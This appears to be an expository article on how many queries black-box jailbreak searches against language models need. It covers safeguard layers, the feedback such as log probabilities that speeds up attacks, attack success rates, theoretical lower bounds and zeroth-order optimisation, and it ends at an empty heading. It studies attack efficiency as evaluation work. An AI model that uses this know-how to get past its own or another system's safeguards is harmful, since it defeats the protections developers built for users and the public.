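# How many queries black-box jailbreak search needs

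## The search problem and what a query returns

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to produce content that its safeguards should block. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon, but an attacker can reword the request and try again. An attacker with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) could guide the rewording with gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would shift the output. Most commercial developers don't release the weights of their leading models, which leaves attackers with the black-box setting. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) defines this setting as query access alone, where the attacker reads the target's text but can't see its weights, gradients or logits (the raw scores from which a model picks each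 next piece of text).

A black-box search works by trial and error. Each trial is a query, which consists of one prompt sent to the target and the target's answer. The query complexity of the search is the number of queries it needs to succeed with a stated probability on a stated class of problems. We can't calculate this number without first defining what counts as success and what the searcher learns from a failed query.

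### What stands between a prompt and a harmful answer

The target is the model together with its safeguards, which work in two different ways. Trained refusals are part of the model itself. The developer fine-tunes it on examples until it refuses harmful requests. The same network that could write the harmful answer then writes a refusal, because training made those words more probable after such a request. Unusual wording in the request can make them less probable again. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) count fine-tuning among the most common defences and say it gives durable protection with little overhead per answer, though each new model must be fine-tuned separately.

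A separate classifier is a second model that scores prompts or answers for harmfulness, and the system blocks any that score above a threshold. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built such a system at Anthropic. One classifier checks the prompt, and another rescores the answer as it is generated and stops it if the score gets too high. The model with classifiers refused more than 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% without them. But because the second classifier scores the answer without the prompt, it can miss harmful answers that look harmless on their own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore tried an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with its prompt. This takes about 50% more computation.

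Current products stack these layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its Astra model, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of abuse. Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker has to get a single prompt past every layer, and a failure alone seldom shows which layer blocked it. If three independent layers each let through one prompt in ten, only one in a thousand would pass all three. Real layers can share blind spots, so the true share may be much higher.

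### The problem stated formally

Let *P* be the set of all prompts the interface accepts, *x* a harmful request that the target *T* would normally refuse, and *T*(*p*) the target's answer to a prompt *p*. A judge *J*, which may be a person or a program, scores how far that answer fulfils *x*. Given a threshold τ and a query budget *B*, the searcher must find, within *B* queries, some *p* in *P* such that

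*J*(*x*, *T*(*p*)) > τ.

*Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (Cui, Mao and colleagues, 2025) states the aim in nearly this form. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the judge's score to 0 or 1 and stops at the first success. The success rate at *N* is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of *N* queries succeeds. Xu and colleagues give the judge the original request but not the reworded prompt, because the rewording may hide what the attacker wanted.

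*T*(*p*) can vary between queries because language models usually sample their answers. The same prompt can fail once and pass the next time, so *DoubtProbe* (2026) treats success as a probability over the target's sampling. A searcher can use the next query to try a new prompt or retry an old one.

The judge is also a choice, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists the usual options: a check for a particular string in the answer, a second language model, human labels, or a trained classifier. Changing only the threshold for success can change the verdict. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a guarded model. No report answered all ten at half the detail of an unguarded model. When the standard was raised to similar detail, no participant got past six. A lenient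 judge shortens every search, so a query count means very little unless the judge is reported with it.

### How large the space is

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens, the length of a short sentence. Trying them all is infeasible, since a machine that had tried a million every second since the Big Bang would have tried only about 4 × 10²³ of them.

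The number of queries a search needs depends on how common successful prompts are where the searcher looks and how well the answers guide the search towards them, not just on the size of the prompt space. If one in a thousand prompts from some source passes the judge, random draws from that source take a thousand queries on average to find one, whether the whole space holds a million prompts or 10⁹⁴.

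### What an answer reveals

The poorest feedback is one bit: blocked or not blocked. A hundred failures in a row then look alike, and nothing marks out the prompt that nearly worked. Claude's interface gives slightly more than this. When a classifier intervenes, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the answer ends with a stop reason of "refusal", and a category and an explanation come with it. (How many bits an answer leaks, and what that implies for the smallest possible count, is a calculation of its own.)

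Token probabilities give a search far more information than the response text alone. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some interfaces return the logarithms of the highest ones. Suppose two prompts both draw a refusal, but one of them has raised the chance of a compliant opening from one in ten thousand to one in fifty. The refusals may be identical, while the probabilities show that one prompt came much closer to succeeding. Xu and colleagues attribute the prominence of attacks that use these scores to how informative the feedback is, which makes the search efficient.

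Google has removed log probabilities from its newer Gemini models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, introduced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. In 2026 a user reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that calls to Gemini 3 and 3.1 that had worked before now returned an error. J_Kvt asked on the same forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, whether this was a bug, and was told that the 3.x models no longer return log probabilities and that the system was working as intended.

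OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* still lists log probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with a warning that support differs by model. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers who ran tests in March 2026 reported getting them from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, sometimes with bugs, and said that other GPT-5 models return an error stating that reasoning models do not support them. Those tests predate Astra. Even when an interface returns log probabilities, they describe the model's own next token and do not reveal the score of a separate classifier.

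Searchers can run their own judge on the returned text and get a score of, say, three out of ten instead of a bare failure, without further queries to the target. The score's accuracy depends on the judge, and a flat refusal gives it little to grade. OpenAI's interface can also return moderation results for the prompt and the answer. These come from a moderation model that the caller specifies, which may disagree with the classifiers guarding the target.

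Public chat interfaces return the full text of a response by default, unless a filter cuts it short, and most black-box attacks work from that text. How much the text helps an attack depends on the target model. He et al. gave AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that uses earlier answers to choose its next prompt, 100 queries per request. It succeeded on 92% of requests against the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models, but on only 38.5% and 16% against two models from OpenAI's gpt-oss family. He et al. suggest that the gpt-oss refusals are so uniform that the attack can learn little from them. The success rate of Best-of-N, which sends random variations of a prompt and doesn't use the failed answers, fell much less, from 96% against the same Llama model to 92% and 71% against the gpt-oss models. This difference is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two attacks differ in more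 than their use of feedback.

### Fixed lists, adaptive searches and universal jailbreaks

Best-of-N is a non-adaptive search, meaning the searcher could write every prompt before sending the first and uses the answers only to decide when to stop. A short list of hand-written templates is also non-adaptive, but if an evaluator tries each of *K* templates once with the target's random sampling turned off, a budget beyond *K* queries adds nothing. An adaptive search chooses each prompt based on the answers so far. In principle, the best adaptive search never needs more queries than the best fixed list, because it can ignore what it learns. In practice, its advantage lasts only as long as the answers carry information. A defender who reduces each answer to one bit slows the adaptive search but does not affect the fixed list.

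Everything above concerns a single request. A universal jailbreak is one prompt pattern that works on many harmful requests, including unseen ones. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a dangerous technical process raises many questions, and a non-expert needs reliable answers to nearly all of them but cannot check those answers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, whose team at the UK's AI Security Institute works on attacking models, distinguishes a one-off toxic remark from a method that consistently extracts accurate harmful information.

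To find a universal jailbreak, the searcher needs a rule that turns each request *x* into a prompt *p*, and the judge must pass the results for most of a set of requests. Checking each candidate therefore takes more queries. Cunningham and colleagues tested against eight questions and Sharma and colleagues against ten, so one full trial of a candidate takes at least that many queries. Once found, a universal jailbreak may need only a query or two for each further request. Query counts per request and per universal jailbreak therefore measure different things, and comparing them directly is very misleading.

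### Why the count matters

Each query costs the attacker money and takes time. Requesting several answers in one call doesn't avoid this, because OpenAI bills for the tokens of every answer. He and colleagues also count each answer as a separate query. The risk of detection may matter more than the money. He and colleagues measure search effort in queries to the target partly because providers limit them, and because repeated adversarial prompts can trigger abuse detection, warnings or account suspension. OpenAI's interface accepts a stable identifier for each end user, which helps the company detect people who break its rules. OpenAI also sets stricter limits on what Astra will answer for accounts it assesses as higher risk. The target may therefore become harder to jailbreak during a long search, but the formal statement above treats *T* as fixed.

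Davies measures the effort needed to break a model in hours. His team needed about ten minutes to break one model with a public attack it already knew, and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. The team had still broken every model it tried. Safeguards that only increase the effort an attack takes can be worth having, and counting queries is a way to measure that increase.

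A tester can use the number of queries to judge how much a failed search proves. Suppose each query is an independent draw that succeeds with probability *q*. The chance that all *N* fail is (1 − *q*)^*N*, so after *N* failures the tester can say with 95% confidence that *q* is below about 3/*N*. After 3,000 failures, that bound is one in 1,000. Those failures are almost no evidence against a weakness that one draw in 100,000 would hit, because a search of that length would miss it 97% of the time. The bound also applies only to the tester's source of prompts, and an attacker with a better source has a different *q*.

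The formula does not apply to human testers, because their attempts are not independent, but their results still depend on who is searching. Cunningham and colleagues tested a two-stage version of their classifiers with red-teamers, people paid to look for flaws, who sent 569,000 queries. The red-teamers found five attacks that got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions, but no single jailbreak that got it to answer all eight in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Experts outside that programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

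## The fewest queries any search could need

Unlike a failed search of any length, a lower bound can rule out a better method, because it holds for every method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The bound has to cover a whole class of possible targets, because for any single fixed target that has a jailbreak, some method happens to send the right prompt first and needs only one query.

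Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, defines the cost of a class *F* accordingly. For each method *A*, take the target *f* in the class on which *A* needs the most queries on average. Then pick the method whose worst case is smallest:

cost of *F* = min over *A* of max over *f* of E[number of queries *A* needs on *f*].

Only queries count here, and the searcher may compute for as long as it likes between them, so a problem that is hard to compute can still need few queries. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization* (Droste, Jansen and Wegener, 2003) gives the example of finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network, a problem with no known fast algorithm. In a network of 100 points, 4,950 queries are enough to check whether each pair is connected. The searcher can then work out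 the solution, however long that takes, and present it with one more query.

### The counting bound

The basic lower bound comes from the same work, which Droste and colleagues published as a journal article in 2006. Let *S* be a set of prompts, any of which could be the only one that works, and let each answer take at most *k* different values. Against the worst target in the class, every method then needs an average of at least

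⌈log_*k* |*S*|⌉ − 1

queries, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The proof treats a search as a branching plan. The plan fixes the first prompt, and each possible answer leads to its own second prompt, so there are at most *k* second prompts, *k*² third prompts and so on. With yes/no answers, a plan of three queries contains at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different prompts. The searcher can only send prompts that are in the plan, so the plan must include all |*S*| prompts to be sure of finding the one that works. It must therefore be about log_*k* |*S*| queries long. Most of the prompts come at the end of the plan, so the average search is only about one query shorter than the longest.

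Making random choices can't bring the average below this bound. A searcher who does so is in effect picking one plan at random from many. If every prompt in *S* is equally likely to be the solution, each plan needs at least that many queries on average, and so does any mixture of them.

For the 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, log₂ |*S*| is about 312, so a search with one-bit answers needs about 311 queries. If the target returned a score with a thousand distinguishable values, the bound would fall to about 30. Doubling the prompt length to 40 tokens squares the number of prompts but only doubles the bound, so a huge number of possible prompts doesn't by itself make a search long.

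To finish in 311 queries, the searcher would have to halve the remaining candidates with every answer. When only one prompt works, the answer "blocked" rules out only the prompt just sent. *The Unrestricted Black-Box Complexity of Jump Functions* (Buzdalov, Doerr and Kever, 2016) explains that the counting bound is often too low because it assumes that all *k* answers can occur at every step, and about equally often. In the paper's examples, some answers are rare, and others can be predicted from earlier answers.

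### Search without structure

Suppose that exactly one prompt works and that a failure reveals nothing about the others, a problem computer scientists call searching for a needle in a haystack. After *m* failures, the remaining |*S*| − *m* prompts are all equally likely to work, so no order of trying them is better than any other. Droste and colleagues show that the best search needs (|*S*| + 1)/2 queries on average. That is about 5 × 10⁹³ for our 20-token prompts, compared with a counting bound of 311. A searcher who draws at random and forgets past attempts needs |*S*| queries on average, so remembering them saves only about half the queries.

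Most targets have more than one jailbreak. If *R* prompts work and they lie at random in the searcher's list, they cut the failures into *R* + 1 stretches of equal average length. The first success then comes, on average, at query

(|*S*| + 1)/(*R* + 1).

With *R* = 1 this is the haystack result. When *R* is large, it is close to 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of prompts that work. As with random draws, the number of queries then doesn't depend on the size of the space for a given *r*, and a cleverer searcher does no better.

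The counting argument also applies when, for all the searcher knows, each prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. A plan with yes/no answers and *N* queries contains at most 2^*N* − 1 prompts, so its chance of success is at most (2^*N* − 1)/1,000. An even chance of success therefore takes at least nine queries. Without structure, it takes 693. Both figures assume the same share of working prompts and the same one-bit answers, and they differ only in how much a failure reveals about the prompts not yet tried.

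### What structure is worth

Droste and colleagues work out how many guesses it takes to find one hidden string of *n* bits under several kinds of feedback. With *n* = 312, there are about as many strings as there are 20-token prompts. The table gives the average number of guesses that the best method needs for each kind of feedback.

| What the searcher learns from each guess | Queries needed |
|---|---|
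| A weighted sum that gives away every bit | fewer than 2 |
| How many bits are right | at least 37 |
| How many bits are right before the first wrong one | about 156 |
| Only whether the whole string is right | about 4 × 10⁹³ |
| How many ones the guess contains, unless it is the solution | about 4 × 10⁹³ |

The counting bound in the last row, only 37 queries for 313 different answers, is misleading. The searcher gets a varied numerical score, but the score depends only on the guess and not on where the solution lies, so it is no more useful than being told that the guess failed. A judge that grades refusals on politeness would produce this kind of feedback.

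Crude feedback can also be useful. Buzdalov and colleagues study a case in which the searcher learns only whether all *n* bits of a guess are right, exactly half are right, or neither. Nearly every guess far from the halfway point gets the same answer, yet the best search needs only *n* queries plus a number of the order of √*n*. The first √*n* or so queries barely narrow the search, and after that the searcher gains about one bit per query. For *n* = 312, the counting bound gives a minimum of 196 queries, whereas their sharper bound gives 311.

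Experiments are needed to find where a language model falls between these cases. The search can be slow even if log |*S*| is small, and fast even if |*S*| is huge.

The counting bound is also weak when the target returns text. There are 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token answers, as many as there are 20-token prompts, so *k* equals |*S*|, the logarithm is 1 and the bound is zero. Most of that variety has no bearing on which prompts work, so a useful bound for text has to measure how informative an answer is rather than how many answers are possible.

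### Bits leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, a paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, propose such a measure. They suppose that the attacker wants to learn some hidden property of the target, such as whether an attack succeeds. Each query returns a signal, which may be text alone or text with extras such as logits. The mutual information *I* between the signal and the property is the average amount, in bits, by which one signal reduces the attacker's uncertainty about the property. Their theorem puts the minimum number of queries for an error probability ε at

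*N* ≥ log₂(1/ε) / *I*.

With an error of 1% and a leak of 0.01 bits per query, this comes to 664 queries. Doubling the leak halves the count.

To test the relation, they attacked seven models: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacks tried to jailbreak a model, extract its hidden system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), or recover text that training had made it forget. Two of the attacks, GCG and PAIR, adapted to the answers. A third sent paraphrases and used no feedback except whether it had succeeded. Each search stopped at 2,000 queries. A jailbreak counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation model flagged the answer as harmful in any category, which is a looser standard than whether the answer would help anyone do harm.

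Kaneko and Baldwin report that attacks needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer text, about a hundred when the attacker also saw logits, and a few dozen when the attacker saw the model's full reasoning. The first figure may be too low because the experiment capped searches at 2,000 queries. Making the model's sampling less random reduced the leaked information and raised the number of queries needed.

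They then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leak, both on logarithmic scales, where the predicted relation is a straight line with slope −1. Across the seven models, the fitted slopes ran from −0.97 to −1.03 for the adaptive attacks and from −0.32 to +0.26 for the paraphrase attack. One would expect a flat line for the paraphrase attack, because extra information can't speed up an attack that doesn't use it.

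The adaptive slopes match the prediction very closely, perhaps too closely. Kaneko and Baldwin give each model a p-value, which is low when the slope differs from −1 by more than chance would explain, and they describe it as the smallest from the separate task regressions. They say every adaptive value is above 0.05, although their table lists 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. One value that low is unsurprising among so many regressions, but the high values are harder to explain. If the prediction held exactly and three regressions were independent, the smallest of their p-values would exceed 0.85 only about three times in a thousand, yet it does so for all three OLMo models. Either the table's caption misdescribes the values or the error estimates are too wide. The table also describes the slopes for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as averages over three tasks, although the set-up assigns those models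 to the jailbreak task alone.

A slope of −1 shows that the count is proportional to 1/*I*, but not that log₂(1/ε) is the right constant. Kaneko and Baldwin put the gain from logits or visible reasoning at about half a bit per query. If adding half a bit cuts the count tenfold, text alone must leak about 0.056 bits per query. Their formula then gives a minimum of about 120 queries at 1% error, well below the thousand the attacks took.

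### Where the proof fails

The printed proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result which limits how accurately anyone can guess a hidden quantity from partial information. For a yes/no property with both values equally likely, there is one bit to learn. Fano's inequality requires the answers to supply at least 1 − *h*(ε) bits of it, where *h*(ε) is the uncertainty that remains when the guess is wrong with probability ε. Since *N* queries supply at most *N* × *I* bits, this gives

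*N* ≥ (1 − *h*(ε)) / *I*.

The right-hand side can never exceed 1/*I*, however small the permitted error, because a yes/no property holds at most one bit. At 1% error it is 0.92/*I*. Kaneko and Baldwin get 6.64/*I* instead. They observe that the remaining uncertainty is less than log₂(1/ε) and conclude that the answers must supply at least log₂(1/ε) bits. This doesn't follow, because an upper limit on what remains unknown can't raise the amount the attacker has to learn.

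The theorem's proof is flawed, and the theorem itself is false for yes/no properties. If one answer reveals the property with certainty, the leak is one bit and the attacker needs only one query, but the formula gives a minimum of seven for an error of 1%.

The factor log(1/ε) does belong in a related result, the standard bound for telling two hypotheses apart. Suppose the answers follow one probability distribution if the property holds and another if it doesn't. The Kullback–Leibler divergence *D* between them is the average evidence, in bits, that one answer gives for the true hypothesis over the false one. Across *N* queries the evidence adds up to at most *N* × *D*, if *D* is the value for the most revealing query. The attacker's verdict rests on those answers alone, so it can't separate the hypotheses better than the answers do. To be wrong with probability at most ε under either hypothesis,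 the attacker needs

*N* ≥ (1 − 2ε) log₂((1 − ε)/ε) / *D*.

For small ε the numerator is close to log₂(1/ε), so Kaneko and Baldwin have roughly the right numerator but the wrong denominator. *I* can't exceed one bit here, while *D* has no upper limit. Yet in their argument that an attacker can reach the bound, they equate *I* with the average of two such divergences (one in each direction) and treat *D* and *I* as equal up to a factor of two.

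Suppose the answer is "yes" 60% of the time if the property holds and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Then *I* is 0.029 bits and *D* is 0.117. For 1% error, the printed theorem requires at least 229 queries, while the standard bound requires at least 56. A majority vote over 141 answers is wrong less than 1% of the time, which contradicts the theorem. An attacker who stops as soon as one answer leads the other by twelve also errs less than 1% of the time and needs about 59 queries on average, so the standard bound is nearly exact.

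In this example *D* is four times *I*, and the ratio stays close to four whenever the two hypotheses are equally likely and the two distributions nearly coincide. For small leaks, the query count therefore still scales as 1/*I*, but with a smaller constant than Kaneko and Baldwin give. This is why the experiments could show slopes near −1 even though the proof is wrong.

Their version for a hidden quantity with many possible values is on firmer ground. If the attacker has to identify one of *K* equally likely strings, Fano's inequality gives

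*N* ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*.

This bound is well suited to extracting a hidden system prompt. With 10⁹⁴ possible strings, 1% error and one bit per query, it gives about 308 queries, nearly the same as the counting bound. The two agree because a yes/no answer carries at most one bit.

### Inferring a property and finding a prompt

Even a correct bound on the queries needed to infer a yes/no property of a target would not be a bound on the queries needed to find a jailbreak. An attacker needs to learn which prompts work, and a yes/no property doesn't include that information. An attacker can be certain that a target has exactly one working prompt and still need 5 × 10⁹³ queries to find it. An attacker can also find a working prompt on the first attempt without having inferred anything about the target.

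Kaneko and Baldwin introduce the property as something the attacker computes from the model's reply, such as a success label, but their theorem treats it as a fixed hidden fact that exists before the first query and shapes every answer. If the label comes from running a moderation model on the reply, the text already determines it, and logits can't add any information about it. The estimated gain of half a bit must then come from something else, possibly the estimator, a small trained network that may predict the label more easily when it also receives logits. This weakens the claim that leaked bits explain the drop in queries, but it doesn't cast doubt on the drop itself, which was counted directly.

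If exactly one of *K* prompts works, finding it amounts to identifying it, so the many-valued bound does apply. The leak *I* then counts only information about which prompt works. The first query in a haystack of 10⁹⁴ prompts supplies about 3 × 10⁻⁹² bits, while an answer from a well-structured target can supply a bit or more. Extra signals such as logits help a search only as far as they narrow down which prompt works.

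### A proof that some prompt exists

A different kind of limit drew wide notice in 2026. In June, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. His article, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, appeared in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* (Vassilev, 2026). The proof in the preprint (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics.

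There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, so the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits" is true for some forbidden prompts. Suppose a program goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until a checker confirms the statement for some *x*, and then outputs that *x*. The program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount of code, so for large *n* it is far shorter than *n* bits. If it ever stopped, it would have output a prompt that only programs longer than *n* bits can output, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is true for some.

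Vassilev's argument does not establish its conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable truth concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a safety filter can block the prompt without proving anything about that length. A filter that refuses every request is a finite set of guardrails, and no prompt defeats it. Such a system would be useless, so a convincing impossibility proof would have to use the requirement that harmless requests get through, and Vassilev's does not. Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, but their prompts have a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. A table could in principle list the correct verdict for each, though nobody could build one. Every useful language model may well have a jailbreak, but the theorem is weaker evidence for that than the record of Davies's team at the UK's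 AI Security Institute, which had broken every model it tried.

Even if a defeating prompt always exists, finding it could take one query or 5 × 10⁹³, because its existence doesn't determine what share of prompts work or how much a failed query reveals. Vassilev points out that his proof gives attackers no method for finding such a prompt. He recommends constant testing, regular updates to the guardrails and preparation for quick recovery after a breach. He told NIST that the aim is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". His theorem can't show whether a given system has reached that state.

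## What zeroth-order optimisation guarantees for continuous inputs

Zeroth-order optimisation searches for a good input using only a function's values, or scores, and never its gradient. The input is a list of *d* real numbers, each of which the searcher can change by any amount, and a small change in the input makes only a small change in the score. Each query therefore reveals something about nearby inputs, which makes these scores more useful for guiding a search than many others. For several classes of function, mathematicians have proved how many queries are enough and how many any method must make. None of these guarantees applies to text without further argument, because a prompt consists of tokens, not real numbers.

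### Estimating a gradient from values

Let *f*(*x*) be a score that the searcher wants to make as small as possible, such as a judge's rating of how firmly the target refuses. The gradient of *f* at *x* is a list of *d* slopes, one for each coordinate, and a short step in the opposite direction reduces *f* fastest. To estimate the slope for coordinate *i*, the searcher can query *x*, add a small amount μ to that coordinate alone, query again and compute

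(*f*(*x* + μ*e*ᵢ) − *f*(*x*)) / μ,

where *e*ᵢ has a 1 in place *i* and zeros elsewhere. The value at *x* serves for every coordinate, so the whole gradient costs *d* + 1 queries.

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. With 4,096 numbers per embedding, a 20-token prompt has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 coordinates. If a searcher could adjust these numbers directly and see a score, one gradient would take 81,921 queries, and a search of 100 gradient steps would need about 8.2 million.

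The alternative is to change all the coordinates at once. The searcher draws a random direction *u* and uses two queries to compute

*g* = (*f*(*x* + μ*u*) − *f*(*x*)) / μ × *u*.

The fraction is the slope of *f* along *u*. A single estimate is poor because it measures only one direction out of 81,920, but it is right on average. For example, if the true gradient is (3, 1) and *u* is equally likely to be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−1, −1), the slopes are 4, 2, −2 and −4. Multiplying each direction by its slope gives the estimates (4, 4), (2, −2), (2, −2) and (4, 4), which average to (3, 1). *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) explains that this works in any number of dimensions if the components of *u* are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1.

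The searcher can also average the estimates from *K* directions, using *K* + 1 queries. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out that for any μ above zero, the result estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of *f*, in which each value is replaced by an average over the surrounding region. They also prove that, with normally distributed directions, the estimate is identical to one from REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that tries random actions and favours those that score better than a baseline. Here the random changes to *x* are the actions and *f*(*x*) is the baseline.

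### Where the factor *d* comes from

The four estimates in the example average to the true gradient, but their squared lengths (32, 8, 8 and 32) average 20, twice the gradient's squared length of 10. The factor is two because the example has two dimensions. In *d* dimensions, if every *u* has squared length *d*, the estimate's squared length is on average *d* times the gradient's. With 81,920 coordinates, a typical estimate is about 286 times as long as the gradient, and nearly all of that length is in useless directions.

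The searcher has to take shorter steps to compensate. Suppose *f* is smooth, which in this field means that its gradient changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. Let ‖∇*f*‖ be the length of the gradient. If the searcher moves by −γ*g*, where γ sets the step size, *f* falls on average by at least

γ‖∇*f*‖² − ½*L*γ²*d*‖∇*f*‖².

The first term is the decrease in *f* from moving downhill, and the second is the most that curvature can reduce it. The best choice is γ = 1/(*Ld*), which guarantees an average decrease of ‖∇*f*‖²/(2*Ld*). A step along the true gradient guarantees a decrease of ‖∇*f*‖²/(2*L*), which is *d* times as large.

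Each random step therefore makes 1/*d* of the progress of a gradient step. At two queries per step, matching one gradient step in the embedding example takes up to 163,840 queries, about twice as many as measuring every coordinate. Random directions let the search start moving after two queries, but the total number needed still depends on *d*. Nesterov and Spokoiny (2015) likewise conclude in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* that, for a wide range of problems, such methods usually need at most *d* times as many steps as ordinary gradient methods.

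### The main rates and their assumptions

Most of the guarantees are for convex functions, which are bowl-shaped: a straight line between two points on the graph never dips below the graph. A search on a convex function can't get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest. *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013) extended the theory to smooth, non-convex functions with random noise in their values. The table shows how the number of queries grows with *d* and with the permitted error ε, leaving out constants. Nesterov and Spokoiny's rates are given as Ghadimi and Lan restate them from an earlier version of Nesterov and Spokoiny's paper.

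| Function and feedback | What the search achieves | Queries grow as | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth and convex, exact values | A value within ε of the minimum | *d*/ε | Nesterov and Spokoiny |
| Smooth, not convex, exact values | A squared gradient below ε | *d*/ε | Nesterov and Spokoiny |
| Smooth, not convex, pairs of values with the same noise | A squared gradient below ε | *d*/ε² | Ghadimi and Lan |
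| Convex, pairs of values with the same noise | A value within ε of the minimum | *d*/ε², and no method does better | Duchi and colleagues |
| Convex, one value for each draw of noise | A value within ε of the minimum | at least *d*²/ε² | Duchi and colleagues |

Without convexity, the guarantee is only that the search reaches a point with a small gradient, which could be a local minimum far above the global minimum, or a plateau. If every input near the starting point gets an equally firm refusal, the gradient there is zero, and the search meets the guarantee before taking a step.

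Noise matters because the searcher divides the difference between two values by the small number μ. If each value carries an independent error of about 0.1 and μ is 0.001, the estimated slope is off by more than 100. When both values carry the same noise, most of it cancels in the subtraction. Someone running a simulation can arrange this by reusing the same random numbers, but someone querying another company's system may not be able to. Duchi and colleagues give a bound for convex functions with slope at most 1, on a ball of radius 1, when each value has fresh noise with variance 1. For an error of 0.1 in 81,920 dimensions, the bound is about 42 billion queries. This bound covers the hardest functions in the class, and fresh noise raises the number of queries only a little for linear functions.

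The paper's lower bound for pairs depends on *d* and ε in the same way as its method's guarantee, but the constants are far apart. If *R* is the radius of the region and *G* the steepest slope, *f* differs from its value at the centre by at most *RG*. To get within 1% of *RG* in 81,920 dimensions, every method needs at least 1.4 million pairs against the hardest functions, while the paper's method is guaranteed to succeed only after about 3.3 billion. For errors above 4.2% of *RG*, the lower bound is at most one pair. A jailbreak search has to push the score past a threshold, not to the minimum, so the bound might rule out very little even if a target met all the assumptions.

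Duchi and colleagues also find that averaging several directions at each step cuts the number of steps but not the total number of queries, which depends on *d* either way.

*Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) proves that the number of queries deterministic methods need has a lower bound that grows nearly as the square of the dimension, even with exact values and unlimited computation between queries. The proof uses a set of answers that fits two functions with no acceptable solution in common, so whatever the method returns is wrong for at least one of them. This doesn't contradict the linear rates in the table, because those are for methods that choose directions at random.

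### Learning only which of two points is better

A searcher who can't get a numerical score may still be able to find out which of two inputs scores lower. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) analyses this kind of feedback for smooth functions that are also strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The searcher picks two points and receives one bit indicating which scores lower, though the bit may be wrong.

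If every comparison is correct with the same probability, above one half, reaching an error of ε takes between about *d* log(1/ε) and *d* log²(1/ε) comparisons, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The lower bound agrees with the counting argument for one-bit answers, in which fixing *d* numbers to *b* binary places each takes *db* bits and each comparison gives at most one. The upper bound comes from a method that uses comparisons to find the best value along one coordinate at a time. One bit per comparison is therefore enough for a fast search, provided the function is shaped like a single bowl with no flat regions.

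In practice, comparisons become less reliable as two points get closer in value. If each comparison is between two values with independent, normally distributed noise, the lower bound rises to about *d*/ε² queries and the method needs up to about *d*³/ε². These differ by a factor of *d*², or 6.7 billion in the embedding example, so in high dimensions the results only loosely bound the number of queries needed.

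Seeing noisy values instead of only comparisons doesn't improve the dependence on ε. Jamieson and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, *d*/ε², for a searcher who sees the values, because a value gives little more information than a comparison when the noise is large compared with the difference. A searcher with noisy gradients needs only about 1/ε queries. Jamieson and colleagues warn against comparing their results with those for pairs of queries that share the same noise, since their model draws new noise for every query.

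A safety filter that returns only "blocked" or "not blocked" doesn't provide comparisons of this kind, because any two blocked prompts get the same answer.

### When few coordinates matter

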